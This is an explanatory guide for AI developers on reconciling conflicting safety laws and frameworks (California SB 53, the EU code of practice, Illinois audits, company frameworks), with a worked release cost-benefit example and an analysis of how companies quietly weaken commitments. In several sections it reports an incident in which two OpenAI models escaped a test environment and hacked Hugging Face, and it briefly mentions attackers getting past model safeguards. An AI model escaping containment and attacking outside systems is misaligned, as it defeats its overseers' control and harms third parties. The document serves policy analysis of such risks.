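1. List what is legally binding on you. That depends on where you sell the model, your revenue and how much computing power went into training. Include your contracts and your own published framework, since California can fine a large developer for breaking one. Note rules that start later, too. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the audits begin in January 2028 and that repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

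2. Check that the documents address the same model, danger and stage of release. Rules about release may not cover a model that is still in training. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

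3. Find what each practice rests on, which may be an experiment, an incident, expert opinion or commercial need. Experiments support using several layers of safeguards, since Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten tries get past a model's defences about half the time. Capability thresholds rest mostly on expert opinion. Some practices have mixed origins. OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models in training after the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports one expert's view that the change might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

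4. Compare the cost of following a practice that turns out to be unnecessary with the cost of skipping one that turns out to be needed. Count costs to other people as well as your own, and check which mistake you could undo. You can shorten a test programme next time, but you can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

5. Decide, write down why, and name a date or finding that would reopen the decision.

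### A mid-sized company about to release a model

Suppose a company with revenue of $700 million has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It will sell access in the US and the EU and keep the model on its own computers. Its tests show that the model is much better at biology than its predecessor, but they don't settle whether it could help a novice make a weapon. The staff have three documents to consult.

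| Source | What should happen before release |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| OpenAI's framework | The company decides whether to use outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | The company publishes summaries of its risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part |

The company first checks what the law requires. California's duties apply in full because the company's revenue exceeds $500 million and the model is above the 10^26 threshold. With revenue of $400 million, it would only have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company has not signed the EU code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.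 The act requires it to evaluate the model but lets its own staff do this, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a US think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals. OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI. The law therefore requires a published summary but lets the company decide whether to use outside testers.

All three documents cover the same case, because they all deal with biological weapons at the point of release. The EU code's exception for a model about as safe as an earlier one doesn't apply, because such a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk (European Commission, 2025). The Illinois audits would not help either, because they check whether a company complies with the law. The remaining difference is over the default, like the one between the American College of Physicians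 and the USPSTF.

The case for outside testing rests mainly on expert opinion. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the EU working group on technical safeguards, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that the requirement went beyond the act. No trial has compared releases with and without outside testing. But this company's result is unclear, and staff who want to ship on time have a reason to read it favourably.

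The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Assume that each week of delay costs the company $1.5 million and the evaluators charge $0.4 million. Testing after the internal work is finished would cost 4 × 1.5 + 0.4 = $6.4 million. If the evaluators work alongside the company's own testers and delay release by only a week, the cost is $1.9 million. On the other side of the comparison,

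expected harm avoided = chance that the company's tests missed a danger × chance that outsiders find it × chance that it would otherwise cause a disaster × size of the disaster

With guesses of 5 percent, 50 percent and 10 percent, and a disaster costing $1 billion, this comes to $2.5 million. At that figure, outside testing is worth doing if it overlaps with the company's own tests, but not if it comes afterwards. These inputs are invented, and a real company's would be little better than guesses, so the break-even point is more useful than the $2.5 million figure. Overlapping tests are worthwhile if the chance that the company missed something is above about 4 percent, and later tests if it is above about 13 percent. Staff can sensibly debate whether their tests are that unreliable.

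The company should count the full $1 billion, even though other people would bear most of the loss. If it counted only the tenth it might expect to pay, the benefit would fall to $250,000 and even the cheaper test would look wasteful.

It therefore hires outside evaluators to test for biological misuse alongside its own staff, and decides in advance which results would delay release. A test that could not change the release has little purpose, like a mammogram for a woman who would refuse treatment. If no qualified evaluators are available, under the EU code companies should take the added uncertainty into account. Here that would mean releasing the model with the safeguards a dangerous model would need.

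The company publishes its summary and records the reasons for its decision. It will reopen the decision in six months, or earlier if it trains a more capable model, plans to let people download this one, or learns that outsiders have found a danger its own tests missed. If several rounds of outside testing find nothing new, it can lower its 5 percent estimate and test less.

A developer also needs to write its published framework carefully, and can avoid disputes by settling what its conditions mean before a model meets one of them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattack risk. OpenAI replied that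 the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### Crosswalks and what a matched row can hide

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework or standard to those of another. A developer that already follows one document can use it to find what a second adds. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other guidance. Microsoft provided the one for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard auditors use to certify a company's management of AI. Two rows from that crosswalk are shortened below.

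| NIST framework | Matched parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Internal experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors" take part in regular assessments | Risk assessment; internal audit programme; assessments of the system's impact |
| The system "is demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance | Event logs; operation and monitoring; verification and validation; risk assessment |

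A company with an internal audit programme could mark the first row as done without any outsider having seen its model, and the "and/or" in NIST's wording also allows this. Compliance with both documents would therefore not show whether the company in the example meets the EU code's requirement for outside evaluators. In the second row, NIST describes a result while the ISO headings describe activities, and a company can keep logs and run tests on an unsafe model.

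Other crosswalks are coarser. The one for ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, comes from the standards committee INCITS/AI and maps the whole "Govern" part of NIST's framework to ten clause headings. NIST hosts it, but warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that either document fully covers the other. A better format records the type of match, as Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) does for ISO/IEC 42001. One of its labels is "No Relationship". A developer can improve a plain crosswalk by adding a column for the evidence that would satisfy each side. If an internal audit report would satisfy only one side, the row is not a full match.

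### Following the strictest document

Following the strictest document on each point works when meeting its requirement also meets the others. Incident reporting is an example. According to CSIS, the EU code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California and Illinois normally allow 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A developer can comply with all of these rules by meeting the shortest deadline that applies to each incident.

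The shortcut fails when two good practices conflict. Publishing detailed test results lets outsiders check a company's conclusions, but it can also show attackers which requests got past the filters. The strictest rule on openness would be to publish everything, and the strictest on security would be to publish nothing. As a compromise, the EU code lets a company remove sensitive details from its public summaries, and California's law lets developers redact text to protect security or trade secrets. Developers who redact under the California law must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A developer can give the full results to its evaluators and any regulator entitled to them, and publish the conclusions, marking what it left out. The public still has to take the missing part on trust, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

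Even within the EU code, some practices conflict. Under the code, companies are supposed to give evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, but also to restrict access to unreleased models. The code bars them from storing or analysing evaluators' test inputs without permission, although strict monitoring for misuse would require recording everything. National rules can also conflict. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. While such an order is in force, an American developer can't give a European evaluator access to the models it covers.

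Critics object to the shortcut's cost even where it works. A four-week evaluation costs a small company roughly as much as a large one, so strict rules can protect the market leaders, as the expert in Fortune suggested about OpenAI's proposal. Delay may also help less careful rivals. The reply is that the cost is often smaller than it looks and that rules can scale with company size. California requires less of developers with lower revenue, and smaller signatories of the EU code can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. More importantly, a company that finds a safeguard too expensive is usually weighing its own costs against harm to other people.

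The objection is right that staff time is limited, though. If engineers spend a month preparing a third version of the same report instead of fixing a known weakness, following the strictest document makes the model less safe. A reasonable compromise is to follow the strictest practice where a mistake would be irreversible and to compare how much staff time each practice takes elsewhere.

### Do AI developers behave like doctors?

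Doctors tend to trust their own profession's body, so AI developers probably tend to follow guidance from AI companies. Developers' reliance on their own frameworks fits this, but no one seems to have surveyed them about which body they trust, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with doctors. The available evidence is about which proposals became law. CSIS found that the heaviest proposals for regulating advanced models failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. Legislators in New York and California each put an outside testing requirement in a bill and then removed it, which CSIS connects with industry opposition. AI companies' practice has partly become the legal standard, unlike a medical society's guideline, which competes with other bodies' advice.

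In medicine, outside rules on payment and performance often decide what care patients get, whatever the arguments between guideline panels. The best test of this for AI is a study of what happened to companies' frameworks after California's law took effect. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared each commitment across consecutive versions. For eight revisions, the company had published its own account of the changes. For 64 percent of the 392 important changes, a reader of that account alone could not tell that a commitment had become stronger or weaker, or was new. About half of those changes were mentioned at least vaguely, for example in a statement that the company had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive.

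California has required large developers to justify important changes since January 2026. In the three revisions before that date, 60 percent of changes were not clearly identified, compared with 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no improvement, probably because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The law did affect the documents, since Anthropic now promises a justification within 30 days in nearly the law's own words. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole law as a requirement to disclose intentions rather than to verify compliance.

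OpenAI's change of position doesn't fit the medical pattern well. The company lobbied against California's law in 2025 and asked for a tougher one in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face. The incident seems to have mattered more than the law or the arguments for it.

Disagreement among guidelines let many doctors keep recommending mammograms from age 40, but Zhu's results suggest that it does not have the same effect on AI companies, which often rewrite their commitments. Of 306 existing commitments that changed, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding place. This figure excludes 173 newly added commitments, and counting them as improvements lowers the share to 48 percent. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped "2x"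 from its threshold for automated research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. When there is no agreed threshold, a company can loosen its own without falling below a common standard.

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, with help from Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the twelve companies. Other Claude models that recoded a sample often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or only partial, though the overall percentages moved by only a few points. The study also covers only what companies promise. A company may weaken its text and still test exactly as before, and nobody seems to have tracked whether conflicting guidance changes how developers test. The nearest evidence, which CSIS cites, is a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers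 such as biological or cyber terrorism. A developer that uses another company's framework as a source should compare the old and new texts instead of relying on the announcement.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The mammogram panels had trials that were old but measured deaths, whereas AI safety has experiments on single safeguards and almost no evidence on outcomes. Bengio and colleagues attribute this gap partly to how fast companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions. Researchers also can't run a randomised trial of rare disasters. A developer will therefore seldom find that one practice has clearly better evidence, so the choice depends heavily on comparing drawbacks.

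Conflicts of interest are also harder to manage in AI safety than in medicine. A medical panel can exclude a member with a financial stake or bar them from voting. A company writing its own framework can't exclude itself, so the practices that deserve the most attention are those that burden the company or that outsiders would also recommend.

AI safety guidance goes out of date faster than medical guidance, as Anthropic's repeated revisions in 2026 show, so a developer should plan to review its decision within months.

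Medicine and AI safety differ most in who bears the harm. A conditional medical recommendation leaves the choice to the patient, who will live with the result, so a woman of 42 can justify waiting for a mammogram by her own preferences. When an AI framework leaves a safeguard to the developer's discretion, the developer can't justify a lighter practice that way, because it gains the most from skipping the safeguard and most of the people at risk have no say.

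### Agreeing early or keeping variety

The case for early agreement is partly about cost. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers those of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Both descriptions are fair, since the laws share most of their duties but only Illinois requires audits. OpenAI has wanted less duplication since at least 2025, when Lehane, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California's governor to accept other frameworks as compliance with state law. The risk is that companies would choose the least strict framework. California's law allows a narrow version, in which a state office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly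 as strict as the state's.

Agreement would also make companies easier to compare and remove the excuse that they can loosen safeguards because a rival has looser ones. But the agreement reached so far may reflect few independent judgments. CSIS found that nearly all the rules it compared require a safety framework, risk assessment, safeguards and some publication, and attributes this to the same companies and experts having taken part everywhere. It calls the result a minimum common denominator. Writing today's thresholds into law would also lock in untested guesses, much as Congress kept insurers tied to mammogram advice from 2002.

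Supporters of variety, including CSIS, see the states as laboratories for testing different rules. This works less well for AI than for medicine, because a large developer releases the same model in every state. Once the Illinois audits begin, they will affect companies that also operate in California, leaving no unaudited group of large developers for comparison. Comparing companies is more informative, because they use different thresholds and safeguards.

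Developers should probably agree now on what makes their practices comparable, such as definitions, incident reports and, as Zhu proposes, a list of every important change and its direction. Their thresholds can differ for longer. One company may tighten its safeguards when AI doubles the pace of research and another may wait for a fivefold increase, but outsiders can learn which threshold was too late only if both companies report what happened as their models approached their thresholds.
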